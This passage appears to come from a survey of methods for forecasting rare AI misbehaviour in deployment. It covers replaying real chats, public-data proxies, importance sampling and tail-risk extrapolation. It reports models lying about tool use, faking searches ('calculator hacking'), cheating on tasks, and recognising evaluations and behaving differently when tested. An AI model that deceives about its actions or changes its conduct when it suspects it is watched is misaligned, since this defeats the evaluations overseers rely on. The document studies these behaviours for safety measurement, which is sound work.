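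2. The new model writes the next reply, in a setting that resembles the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and fix the grading instructions for each one. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, they run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

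In this design, the test distribution Q is the old model's traffic and the target distribution P is the new model's traffic. Nobody selects cases for their difficulty or because a model failed on them.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' software, so P covers only part of what people do with these models.

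GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content, such as hate or unsafe advice about self-harm, and most of the others concern deception, such as inventing a tool's output. All 20 are rare, with GPT-5.4's measured rates ranging from 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies.

### Whether misbehaviour will rise or fall

OpenAI already tested new models on *Challenging Prompts*, which are real users' prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. These prompts are as authentic as the conversations in the simulation, so comparing the two methods mostly shows the effect of choosing prompts on which earlier models failed.

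Both methods can forecast whether a new model will misbehave more or less often than the previous one in each of nine categories of disallowed content. Across three releases, that makes 27 forecasts per method.

| Change in the real rate | Forecasts | Simulation correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |

Simulation outperformed the other method only on large changes. On small changes, neither did much better than guessing, which is unsurprising because even a change from 5.6 to 5.5 per 100,000 counts as a decrease.

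Three of the six large changes that Challenging Prompts missed were in extremism. No model failed on any of the extremism prompts, so the test gave no forecast. Without that category, replayed conversations score nine out of ten and Challenging Prompts scores seven, a difference that could easily be chance. The real extremism rates also depend on very few cases. GPT-5.1's rate of 2.0 per 100,000 is about four replies in a sample of 200,000.

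On Challenging Prompts, GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 in all eight remaining categories, and GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5.1 in all eight. In real use, GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 in four of those categories and better in the other four. The mined prompts seem to have measured something like a model's overall strictness on difficult requests, which is a poor guide to any one category.

The failure rates on Challenging Prompts are also far too high, as expected for a set selected for failure, and the size of the error depends on the category. GPT-5.4 failed on 16.9% of the prompts about violence and 6.7% of those about sexual content. In real use, the rates were 13.7 per 100,000 for violence and 110.2 per 100,000 for sexual content. The test therefore overstated the violence rate by a factor of about 1,200 and the sexual content rate by a factor of about 60, and it wrongly ranked violence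 as the more common failure.

### How often misbehaviour will occur

Challenging Prompts can still yield a realistic rate if the evaluator knows how earlier models' scores related to their real rates. For each category, Williams and colleagues fitted the line

log q = α log x + β,

where x is a model's failure rate on Challenging Prompts and q is its rate in real use. They then put in GPT-5.4's score to get a forecast. The line has two unknowns and only three earlier models to determine them, so it is fragile. GPT-5.4 failed on none of the prompts about non-violent crime, and the resulting forecast was 0.7 per 100,000. The real rate was 11.4, and simulation had forecast 12.0.

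Simulation was closer than this baseline in six of nine categories, but its advantage was statistically significant only after changes made since the first forecasts. Those forecasts, which Williams and colleagues registered before GPT-5.4's release, did not beat the baseline significantly (p = 0.13). They improved the simulation after the release but before looking at the outcomes, which lowered p to 0.006. They then corrected an error that had weakened the baseline, and p rose to 0.047. They say this last result should not count as confirmation because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

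A simpler baseline, which assumes that GPT-5.4 will misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 did, had a slightly better average score than simulation (p = 0.66). Simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but errors in common kinds of misbehaviour affect the score most, because it measures how improbable the observed count was under the forecast.

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
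|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. Its worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted a large fall, but the rate tripled.

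Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation's forecast was closer to the new rate than the old rate was in eight of the 11 categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But before a release, an evaluator can't know which categories those will be, only where the simulation predicts a large change. It predicted a change of at least that size in eight categories, and its forecast was closer than the old rate in only four of them.

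The study also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates, on a logarithmic scale, across 60 category-release pairs. Much of this correlation comes from differences between categories, because invented facts are always far more common than praise for extremism. For GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the correlation with the real rates works out at about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates.

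### Errors from the replay environment

A forecast can go wrong because users' conversations have changed, or because the model behaves differently in the replay than in the live product. Let f be the new model's failure probability in the live product and f* its failure probability in the replay. The forecast divided by the real rate is then

E_Q[f*] / E_P[f] = (E_Q[f*] / E_P[f*]) × (E_P[f*] / E_P[f]).

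The first factor on the right is the error from changed conversations, and the second is the error from the replay environment. To separate them, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which gives E_P[f*]. If the replay were perfect, that rate would match the real one.

Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, compared with 21 for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they have since fixed that software. Even a perfect sample of real conversations could not have prevented this error, because the model's behaviour on each test case had changed.

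Changes in what people used the models for mattered less, but they were probably small in this test because GPT-5.4 came out only a few months after GPT-5.2. The rates also varied from week to week for a single model. In the median category, this variation was larger than the change between releases, although updates to the models' instructions may have caused some of it. A model's "real rate" therefore depends on when OpenAI measures it, and Williams and colleagues think using only the most recent conversations might improve the forecasts.

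Agents are harder to replay because their tools act on the outside world. An evaluator cannot let an unreleased model edit live systems, and often cannot restore a system to its state on the day of the original conversation. Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. The simulating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, and a database of past responses, and it had read-only access to network services.

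A judge then saw a real continuation and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulation lacked the extra information and 49.5% of the time when the simulation had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the judge, so the judge may have missed faults that another model would notice. However, replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 gave rates of misbehaviour similar to the real ones, which is better evidence that the simulation works.

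### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators, who cannot use ChatGPT's private logs, can instead use WildChat, the public dataset that Yu and colleagues took their weights from. It contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, collected by giving volunteers free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish the transcripts.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 to forecast how often each model would misbehave. These forecasts differed from the real rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, when guessing would give 50%. WildChat is therefore good enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but it does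 not reliably show which of two similar models is safer.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Within a category, the models' ranking on WildChat correlated with their ranking in real use at 0.57 on average. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat at close to its real rate, even though no model in 2023 could have supplied an example of it.

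The forecasts were much worse for six categories related to agents' work, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger there than in the other categories. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times across all eight kinds of misalignment, which include these six. The two numbers presumably use different kinds of average. The size of the gap is unclear, but the gap is real, since a separate statistical comparison also found significantly worse forecasts for the agentic categories.

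The likely cause is that the sampled conversations gave the model few opportunities to misreport a long task. About two thirds had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's private reasoning, which the grader used to detect deception. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misalignment only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. A grader that sees only the final answer is unlikely to detect the model's uncertainty.

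### Agreement with Petri's ranking

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four developers. They replayed 10,000 prompts with the models and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, the Anthropic tool whose auditor model improvises scenarios to provoke misbehaviour.

The two rankings had a correlation of 0.973 and agreed on 53 of the 55 pairs of models. If there were no ties, one model must have moved past two neighbours while the others stayed in the same order. The two sources of test cases are very different. One consists of short, ordinary and rather dated chats, and the other of long, invented, high-stakes confrontations.

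Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. WildChat may reflect a broad tendency towards safe behaviour that carries over to high-stakes situations, in which case ordinary conversations are a useful guide to serious risks. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary faults, such as making things up or complying too readily, which would also appear in everyday chats. In that case, neither ranking is much help in judging serious risks.

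They do not know which explanation is right, and the correlation is not enough to tell. Both sets of scores also improved over time, and tests of quite different things can correlate if newer models do better on both. Comparing models released within the same few months would remove most of this effect. Comparing WildChat with Petri's separate scores for the most serious behaviours would test the second explanation more directly.

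Some model names are uncertain because Petri's published chart did not label every model, and Sheahan and Carroll inferred some from release dates. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. When they used o3 as the judge instead, only five of 105 pairs changed order, but o3 is an OpenAI model too.

Even if the agreement is genuine, it is only about how the models rank. It gives no reason to expect that a rate measured with Petri would match the rate in real use.

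### Which cases look like tests

A second advantage of real conversations is that they contain fewer signs of a test. Williams and colleagues measured this in three ways for GPT-5.2. They asked separate copies of the model to classify each conversation as real use or an evaluation. Other graders checked the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for reasoning about how somebody would grade or oversee its work, which OpenAI calls *metagaming*.

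| Source of cases | Classified as an evaluation | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

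Scheming means secretly working against the developer's wishes, and reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task awards points. The detector almost always recognized tests for these behaviors and tests of ability, mostly by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request to create a file called `solution.py`. The real conversations it misclassified as tests mainly involved homework or users trying out the model.

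The replayed conversations were nearly indistinguishable from real ones on this measure, but GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. In an actual forecast, a new model continues an older model's conversation and might detect the difference in style. The experiment does not show how often that happens.

The 26.8% figure for scheming tests also depends on the mix of tests. More than half the cases came from a single test about sabotaging a safety evaluation, where GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested 44% of the time. It never mentioned this in eight of the other 14 tests. Giving every test equal weight would lower the average to about 5%.

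### Why weighting cannot remove a cue

Importance weights can correct a test that has too many cases of one kind, but not a test in which every case contains a cue that real use lacks. P(x) is zero for each of those cases, so the weight P(x)/Q(x) is also zero and no result contributes to the average.

An evaluator might ignore the cue and weight only by the situation. Write each case as a situation s and a cue e, where e is 1 if the case looks like a test and 0 if it does not. Suppose e is always 1 in the test and always 0 in real use. Weighting the situations correctly gives Σ P(s) f(s, 1), while the true rate is Σ P(s) f(s, 0). The remaining error is

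Σ P(s) [f(s, 1) − f(s, 0)],

which is the average effect of the cue on the model. If a model cheats on 2% of programming tasks that look like tests and 10% of those that do not, a test with exactly the right mix of tasks will still report 2%.

OpenAI's detector classifies about 5% of real conversations as looking like tests. An evaluator could give these extra weight or compare them with the rest. But they are mostly homework and casual trials of the model, so they provide little information about how the model would behave in, say, a simulated office with a threat of shutdown.

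The error disappears if the cue has no effect on behaviour. A high detection rate is therefore a warning, and the evaluator still has to measure whether the model acts differently.

### How much the cues change behaviour

*The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* reports an experiment on six models from four developers, using prompts that the safety lab Apollo Research had labelled as looking like either tests or ordinary use. The models refused the test-like prompts 7.5 to 13.0 percentage points more often, and the difference was statistically significant for five of the six. If real users' harmful requests look more like the ordinary-use prompts, a safety test would understate how often models comply with them.

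The two groups contain different requests, though, and the test-like ones may deserve more refusals. A better-controlled part of the project added a sentence to the same prompts, stating that this was an evaluation and that safety researchers would review the answers and compare them with behaviour in real use. With this sentence added, Claude Opus refused safety-related prompts less often and Qwen 3 refused them more often. A cue that has opposite effects on two models can change their ranking as well as their refusal rates.

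Agents may even behave worse in tests. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models made the right choice less often in evaluations than in comparable situations in real use, so these evaluations understated the models' safety.

Telling a model the correct purpose of an evaluation and telling it an incorrect one moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions. The gap between these two success rates was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. An agent might mistake a safety test for a test of persistence and work around a restriction that it would otherwise respect. Removing the word "test" from the scenario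 would do little to correct that mistake.

A small experiment on a newer model seems to contradict this, but its prompt came close to revealing the purpose of the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the researcher peralice took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added one line saying that the benchmark measured "agent behaviour". Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The result covers one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

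Newer models also think about evaluation more often. The UK's AI Security Institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) on 2 December. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of runs of one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 26.8% for GPT-5.2, because the model, test and definition all differ. Without a matching figure for real use, we also cannot tell how much of this suspicion the test caused.

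Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.2 go further by linking the suspicion to decisions. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer cheema, investigators examined the model's internal activity in transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit. In 43% of them, a judge model connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether those choices became safer or more harmful, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can use the 43% to correct a measured failure rate.

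### Measures of awareness depend on wording

The evaluator's choice of prompts also affects scores for evaluation awareness. Some detectors work by asking a model directly whether a transcript comes from an evaluation. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) averages the answers to 20 such questions. It reuses four from an earlier set of five and omits the fifth because its wording implied that real conversations always involve a human user. That question would have counted ordinary automated traffic, such as requests from a program that sorts email, as a test.

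Other detectors use a model's internal activity. A researcher records this activity on prompts that announce a test and on prompts that resemble real use, then subtracts one average from the other. The detector's score measures how well the resulting pattern separates other test-like prompts from real ones. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six versions of each kind of announcement, paired them in all 36 ways, and wrapped them around identical tasks.

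Whether larger models seemed more aware depended on the wording of the "real use" prompts. Across four sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, the correlation between size and score ranged from +0.94 to −0.82 when only that wording changed. Two published studies had disagreed about the direction of this trend, and Noël could reproduce both trends by changing the prompt.

The model accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in scores. Adding test items would barely help, because the error comes from differences in how each model responds to each wording. Averaging over many wordings would help much more. The models were small, with at most seven billion parameters in the main comparison. The result concerns only this kind of detector and does not mean that models cannot recognize tests.

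Different measures of evaluation awareness also rank models differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several of them across 37 open models. Models that were better at labelling transcripts as tests did not show a stronger internal signal of awareness (correlation −0.11), nor were they better at detecting a test's intent once the researchers controlled for its format (−0.18). Neither correlation differs significantly from zero.

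In OpenAI's results for GPT-5.2, the detector classified nearly every mathematics problem as a test, but the model never mentioned an alignment test in its reasoning on those problems. An evaluator who reports only what models write about being tested could therefore miss most of what they can detect.

### Failures that a replay misses

Replaying real conversations makes the test representative, but it can still miss rare failures. A sample of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing a failure that occurs once in ten million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the riskier conversations, then correcting for the oversampling.

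They also calculated that a new kind of misbehaviour would have to occur at a rate of about 0.003%, or 20 cases in 700,000 conversations, for their audit to find it reliably. This assumes that the audit notices anything that occurs at least ten times. The main evidence for that assumption is that the audit would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. At a billion replies a day, a failure with a rate just below 0.003% would still happen almost 30,000 times a day.

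Replayed conversations also miss new uses. If a release lets a model make payments for the first time, no earlier conversation contains a request to pay someone, and a larger sample would not help. The GPT-5 releases were fairly similar to one another, and Williams and colleagues caution against treating their results as evidence about larger changes in what a model can do.

The replay also stops after one reply. A new model might lead users to ask different follow-up questions, and some failures may develop only over many turns. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments, but those experiments covered ordinary chats rather than long tasks.

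Independent checks are difficult because the best data are private. WildChat's conversations came from ChatGPT, and OpenAI has validated the dataset only against ChatGPT traffic, so it may predict the behavior of other companies' models less well. Those companies could test this by running the same comparison on their own logs.

The grader is another weak point. OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking labelled both the simulated and the real replies, so the "real rate" is the rate at which that model flagged real replies. If it misses half of all lies about tools, it will probably do so both before and after the release, and the forecast would look accurate even though both numbers were half the true rate. Checking a sample by hand, or with another developer's model, would expose some of these errors.

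To detect deception, the grader also relies on the tested model's written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the AI Security Institute's December announcement, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. A model that stopped writing down its doubts would appear to conceal them less often in both the simulation and real use.

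## Estimating rare failures from deliberately skewed samples

Replayed conversations resemble real use, but rare failures seldom appear in them. An evaluator can instead test mainly situations where failures are likely, then correct the result for the skew. Statisticians call this *importance sampling*. It requires more knowledge of P and Q than most safety evaluators have, and the estimate can be badly wrong without any visible sign.

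### How the correction works

The evaluator draws n test cases from Q and runs the model once on each. Let z be 1 if the model fails and 0 if it passes. The evaluator multiplies each z by the case's importance weight, P(x)/Q(x), and averages the products:

estimate = (1/n) Σ z_i P(x_i)/Q(x_i).

If the test makes a case 500 times too common, a failure on it counts as 1/500 of a failure. Averaged over many repetitions of the whole test, the estimate equals

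Σ Q(x) [P(x)/Q(x)] f(x) = Σ P(x) f(x) = E_P[f],

which is the true rate, so the estimate is unbiased. But Q(x) cancels only where it is above zero. Q must therefore give some chance to every case that can occur under P and on which the model can fail. If Q leaves out some of these cases, the estimate is too low on average by exactly their contribution to the true rate.

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any single test. Its variance is

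(1/n) (E_P[f(x) P(x)/Q(x)] − E_P[f]²).

The first term is large when Q makes some failing cases much rarer than P does. Halving Q(x) for such a case doubles its contribution to the term, and that contribution grows without limit as Q(x) approaches zero. Most samples then contain none of these failures and give estimates that are too low, while the few that contain one give estimates that are far too high.

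If a model always responds to a case in the same way, the best Q produces only failures, in proportion to their probability under P. The variance is then zero because every draw has the same weight, E_P[f]. But E_P[f] is what the evaluator is trying to estimate, so in practice Q can only approximate this ideal.

### The two models again

The half-and-half test made model A look four times worse than model B, although A fails a fifth as often in real use. Suppose the evaluator knows that high-pressure requests make up 0.1% of real use, and tests each model on 500 ordinary and 500 high-pressure requests. Fixing the number of cases in each group is called *stratified sampling*. Each request's weight is its group's share of real use divided by its group's share of the test, which is 0.999/0.5, or about 2, for an ordinary request and 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, for a high-pressure one.

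| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate per 100,000 | 21 | 105 |
| Expected failures in 500 high-pressure requests | 100 | 25 |
| Expected failures in 500 ordinary requests | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Chance of no ordinary failure | 99.5% | 61% |
| Typical estimate per 100,000 in that case | 20 | 5 |
| Standard error calculated from that sample | about 2 | about 1 |

The skewed sample for A contains about 100 failures, and the corrected estimate is nearly always close to the truth. A thousand plain draws from real use would contain 0.2 failures on average, and about 81% of such samples would contain none.

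For B, the most likely estimate is 5 per 100,000, a twentieth of the true rate. Each ordinary failure adds about 200, so the other possible estimates are around 205, 405 and so on. The estimates average 105 over many tests, but no single test gives a figure near 105. In 61% of tests, the evaluator would conclude that B is about four times safer than A, the same wrong ranking the unweighted test gave.

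The calculated standard error reflects only the failures in the sample, so it can miss the uncertainty from failures the sample didn't include. The rule of three is more informative. If a model passes all 500 ordinary requests in a test, its failure rate on such requests could still be as high as 0.6%, or about 600 per 100,000. If two models both pass, the same limit applies to each, so the test cannot establish which is safer.

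Over repeated tests, B's estimate has a standard deviation of 141 per 100,000, compared with 102 for 1,000 plain draws, so the skew makes the estimate less precise. For A, the skew lowers the standard deviation from 46 to 14. This is still well above the calculated standard error of 2 because one test in 200 contains an ordinary failure and overestimates the rate about tenfold.

The estimate is most precise when the number of test cases in each group is proportional to the group's share of real use times the standard deviation of its results. For A, that means about 890 ordinary and 110 high-pressure requests. For B, it means 993 and 7. The best split therefore depends on the model's failure rates, which the evaluator is trying to measure, although a small pilot test can estimate them roughly.

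The weights also have to be right. If high-pressure requests make up 0.3% of real use instead of 0.1%, A's estimate should be about 60 instead of 20, and further testing would not reveal the error. Berthier could calculate the weights for Sudoku puzzles from the generator's rules. A safety evaluator would have to estimate them, for example by classifying a sample of real conversations, which is one reason to combine oversampling with deployment simulation. The high-pressure requests in the test must also resemble the real ones, or the measured failure rate will be wrong even if the weight is correct.

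### Rare inputs and rare answers

A failure rate of one in 10,000 could mean that one request in 10,000 fails every time, so an evaluator has to search for the bad request. It could also mean that every request fails once in 10,000 answers. The evaluator would then have to repeat a request many times, but could choose any one.

Importance sampling is easier to apply to a model's answers than to users' requests. A language model assigns a probability to each *token*, a word or piece of a word, given the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities gives the exact probability of a whole answer, so an evaluator with access to them can calculate the weights. Nobody has a comparable formula for the probability that a real user will send a given request.

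### Searching for rare inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing input distributions with known probabilities. Each input was a string of 21 to 34 tokens, with nearly every token drawn independently from a list such as Spanish words or fragments of Python code. An input counted as a "failure" if a small language model ranked one particular token as the most likely to come next. The model always gives the same answer to the same input, so f(x) is either 0 or 1, and failures are rare only because the inputs that cause them are rare.

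The experiments covered models with one, two and four layers on eight input distributions, with 256 target tokens for each. The true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, according to reference runs on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 model runs, so plain sampling would almost always miss the target token.

Two of the methods used importance sampling. The first sampled tokens more often if they tended to raise the target's score, treating each position separately. The second took a random walk through inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring changes that raised the score. The first did better on the smallest model, but the random walk did better on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

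Wu and Hilton compared these importance sampling methods with two that never search for a failing input. The better of those two records the model's internal state on ordinary inputs, splits each state into two uncorrelated parts, and recombines parts from different inputs. This turns 65,536 recorded states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of artificial states that would produce the target token. This method did worse than importance sampling but better than guessing a constant.

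A search can also fail where such indirect reasoning would succeed. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, which is a kind of scrambled code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular code, but the probability of getting that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

They also point out that any red-teaming method can be used for importance sampling if the evaluator can calculate the weights. A search for harmful prompts could therefore yield a failure rate as well as a list of failures, but only if the evaluator knows how likely the search was to produce each prompt and how likely that prompt is in real use. Published sets of mined prompts don't normally include either probability.

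A later study using the same benchmark, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), makes the importance sampling results look less reliable. Parulekar and Liu note that the search often found no failing input for the rarest targets and returned an estimate of exactly zero. Wu and Hilton's measure of error is undefined at zero, so before applying it, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. An evaluator who doesn't know the true failure rate could not make this adjustment.

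Parulekar and Liu replaced the measure with one that allows zeros and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. They also introduced a method that splits one very rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with many internal states, keeps those closest to producing the target, copies and varies them, and repeats. If one state in ten survives each of six rounds, the estimate is one in a million.

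The best method depended on the error measure. When underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with the recombination method on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the recombination method did best because it tends to overestimate. This may suit an evaluator who wants a safety margin, but it could mislead one who is comparing two models, since the overestimate is larger for rarer failures.

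The reference probabilities are uncertain too. About four examples of a one-in-a-billion event are expected in 4.3 billion draws, which gives a relative standard error of 48%. Both studies also used tiny models, mostly unnatural strings and failures one token long, so they show more about how hard the problem is than about how to solve it for a chatbot.

### Forecasting the worst request

Jones and colleagues instead extrapolate from near misses. A model may pass every test in an evaluation and still be much more likely to fail on some requests than on others. The researchers measure the probability of failure on each request and use the ten highest values to forecast how high that probability will get in a larger sample.

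The method converts each f(x) into a score, ψ = −log(−log f(x)). The researchers assume that the highest scores follow the Gumbel distribution, one of three patterns that the extremes of large samples tend to approach. Under that assumption, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises through the top of the range. They fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it to higher ones.

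Suppose one request in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10^−8, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. The exponent has halved with a tenfold increase in requests, and a straight line in ψ means that it halves again with each further tenfold increase. The forecast failure probability is then 10^−2 for the worst request in 10,000 and 10^−1 for the worst in 100,000. Based on this forecast, an evaluator who had seen no failures would expect a serious one soon after release.

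To test their forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous substances. They mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes much less compute than sampling and grading whole answers. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

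The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. For safety, overestimates are better than underestimates. The forecasts were less useful for choosing between two models as writers of attack prompts. Using them to pick the model that would find the more dangerous prompt for a given budget gave the right answer 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more frequent winner. When the difference was more than a factor of 100, the forecasts gave the right answer 79% of the time.

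A harmful answer can take many forms, so the probability of one fixed sentence understates the risk. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst request would fail more than half the time.

The method assumes that the evaluation and real use draw from the same distribution, so it does not correct for any difference between Q and P. The straight line can also fail if the worst requests differ in kind from the rest. A random sample of 1,000 real requests to model A has a 37% chance of including no high-pressure ones. In that case, every request in the sample has a failure probability of one in 100,000, which gives no basis for forecasting 20%.

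### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied rare answers. They gave five open models 313 undisguised harmful requests. They first generated a single answer to each request by having the model choose its most probable token at each step. They then sampled 10,000 answers to each request and had another model grade them.

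| | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B look equally safe when judged on a single answer per request. With a few answers per request, Llama failed on fewer requests than Qwen, but with about 1,000 or more, Llama failed on more requests. A buyer's choice between them could therefore depend on how many answers the evaluator sampled per request.

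Grading errors could inflate the right-hand column. If the grader flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even for a perfectly safe model. False alarms can account for at most 17.9% of requests for Olmo, so unless the grader errs more often on Llama's answers, most of Llama's 74% must be real.

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They drew answers from a modified, more failure-prone copy of the model and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. If the original fails once in 10,000 answers and the copy fails half the time, the copy's failures have an average weight of 1/5,000.

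The copy has to fail often and in the same ways as the original. A stronger modification produces more harmful answers but also makes the weights more uneven. To balance these effects, Angell and colleagues blended the copy's predictions with the original's or let the original finish an answer that the copy had started. They chose the settings using a tenth of the requests. Blending also ensures that every answer the original could give has some chance of appearing.

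The weighted estimates matched those from 10,000 plain answers while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. According to Angell and colleagues, 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. But 10,000 plain answers contain only one such failure on average, which is too few to confirm an estimate that small. The evidence is stronger for probabilities around one in 1,000, where the plain answers contain about ten failures, but the 95% confidence interval still runs from about half the estimate to nearly twice it.

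Even an exact failure probability for one request is a poor predictor of the probabilities for similar requests. Angell and colleagues had a model rewrite 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to break any safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated failure probability was about one in a million, but it was 19% for the worst of the 25 rewrites. Picking the worst of 25 exaggerates the typical effect of rewording, but changes of several orders of magnitude were common.

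The researchers then used 30% of the rewritten requests to predict the worst failure probabilities among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. The split was random, though, so nearly every request had rewrites in both groups. The test therefore shows that the method can predict results for new wordings of known requests, which is easier than predicting them for new requests.

### Do induced failures resemble natural ones?

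An estimate based on a failure-prone copy is reliable only if the copy's failures resemble the original model's. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, November 2026) tested this against a large set of natural failures. For each of 20 user prompts from WildChat, the researchers sampled 50 million answers from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. They then used a text search to find answers with features such as a swear word, a Chinese character or a mention of goblins.

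These features stand in for more serious misbehaviour because a program can recognize them without error. The benchmark has 21 tasks, each pairing a prompt with a feature. The features' probabilities range from about one in 100,000 to one in ten. For each task, the researchers held back 250 natural examples to compare with the output of the failure-prone copies.

They measured two kinds of mismatch between the original model's failures and the copy's. Let p(y) be the probability of an answer y among the original's failures and q(y) its probability among the copy's failures. The *coverage gap* averages log(p/q) over the original's failures and is high when the copy rarely produces the failures that the original produces. The *realism gap* averages log(q/p) over the copy's failures and is high when the copy produces failures that the original almost never would. Both gaps are zero when p and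 q are identical.

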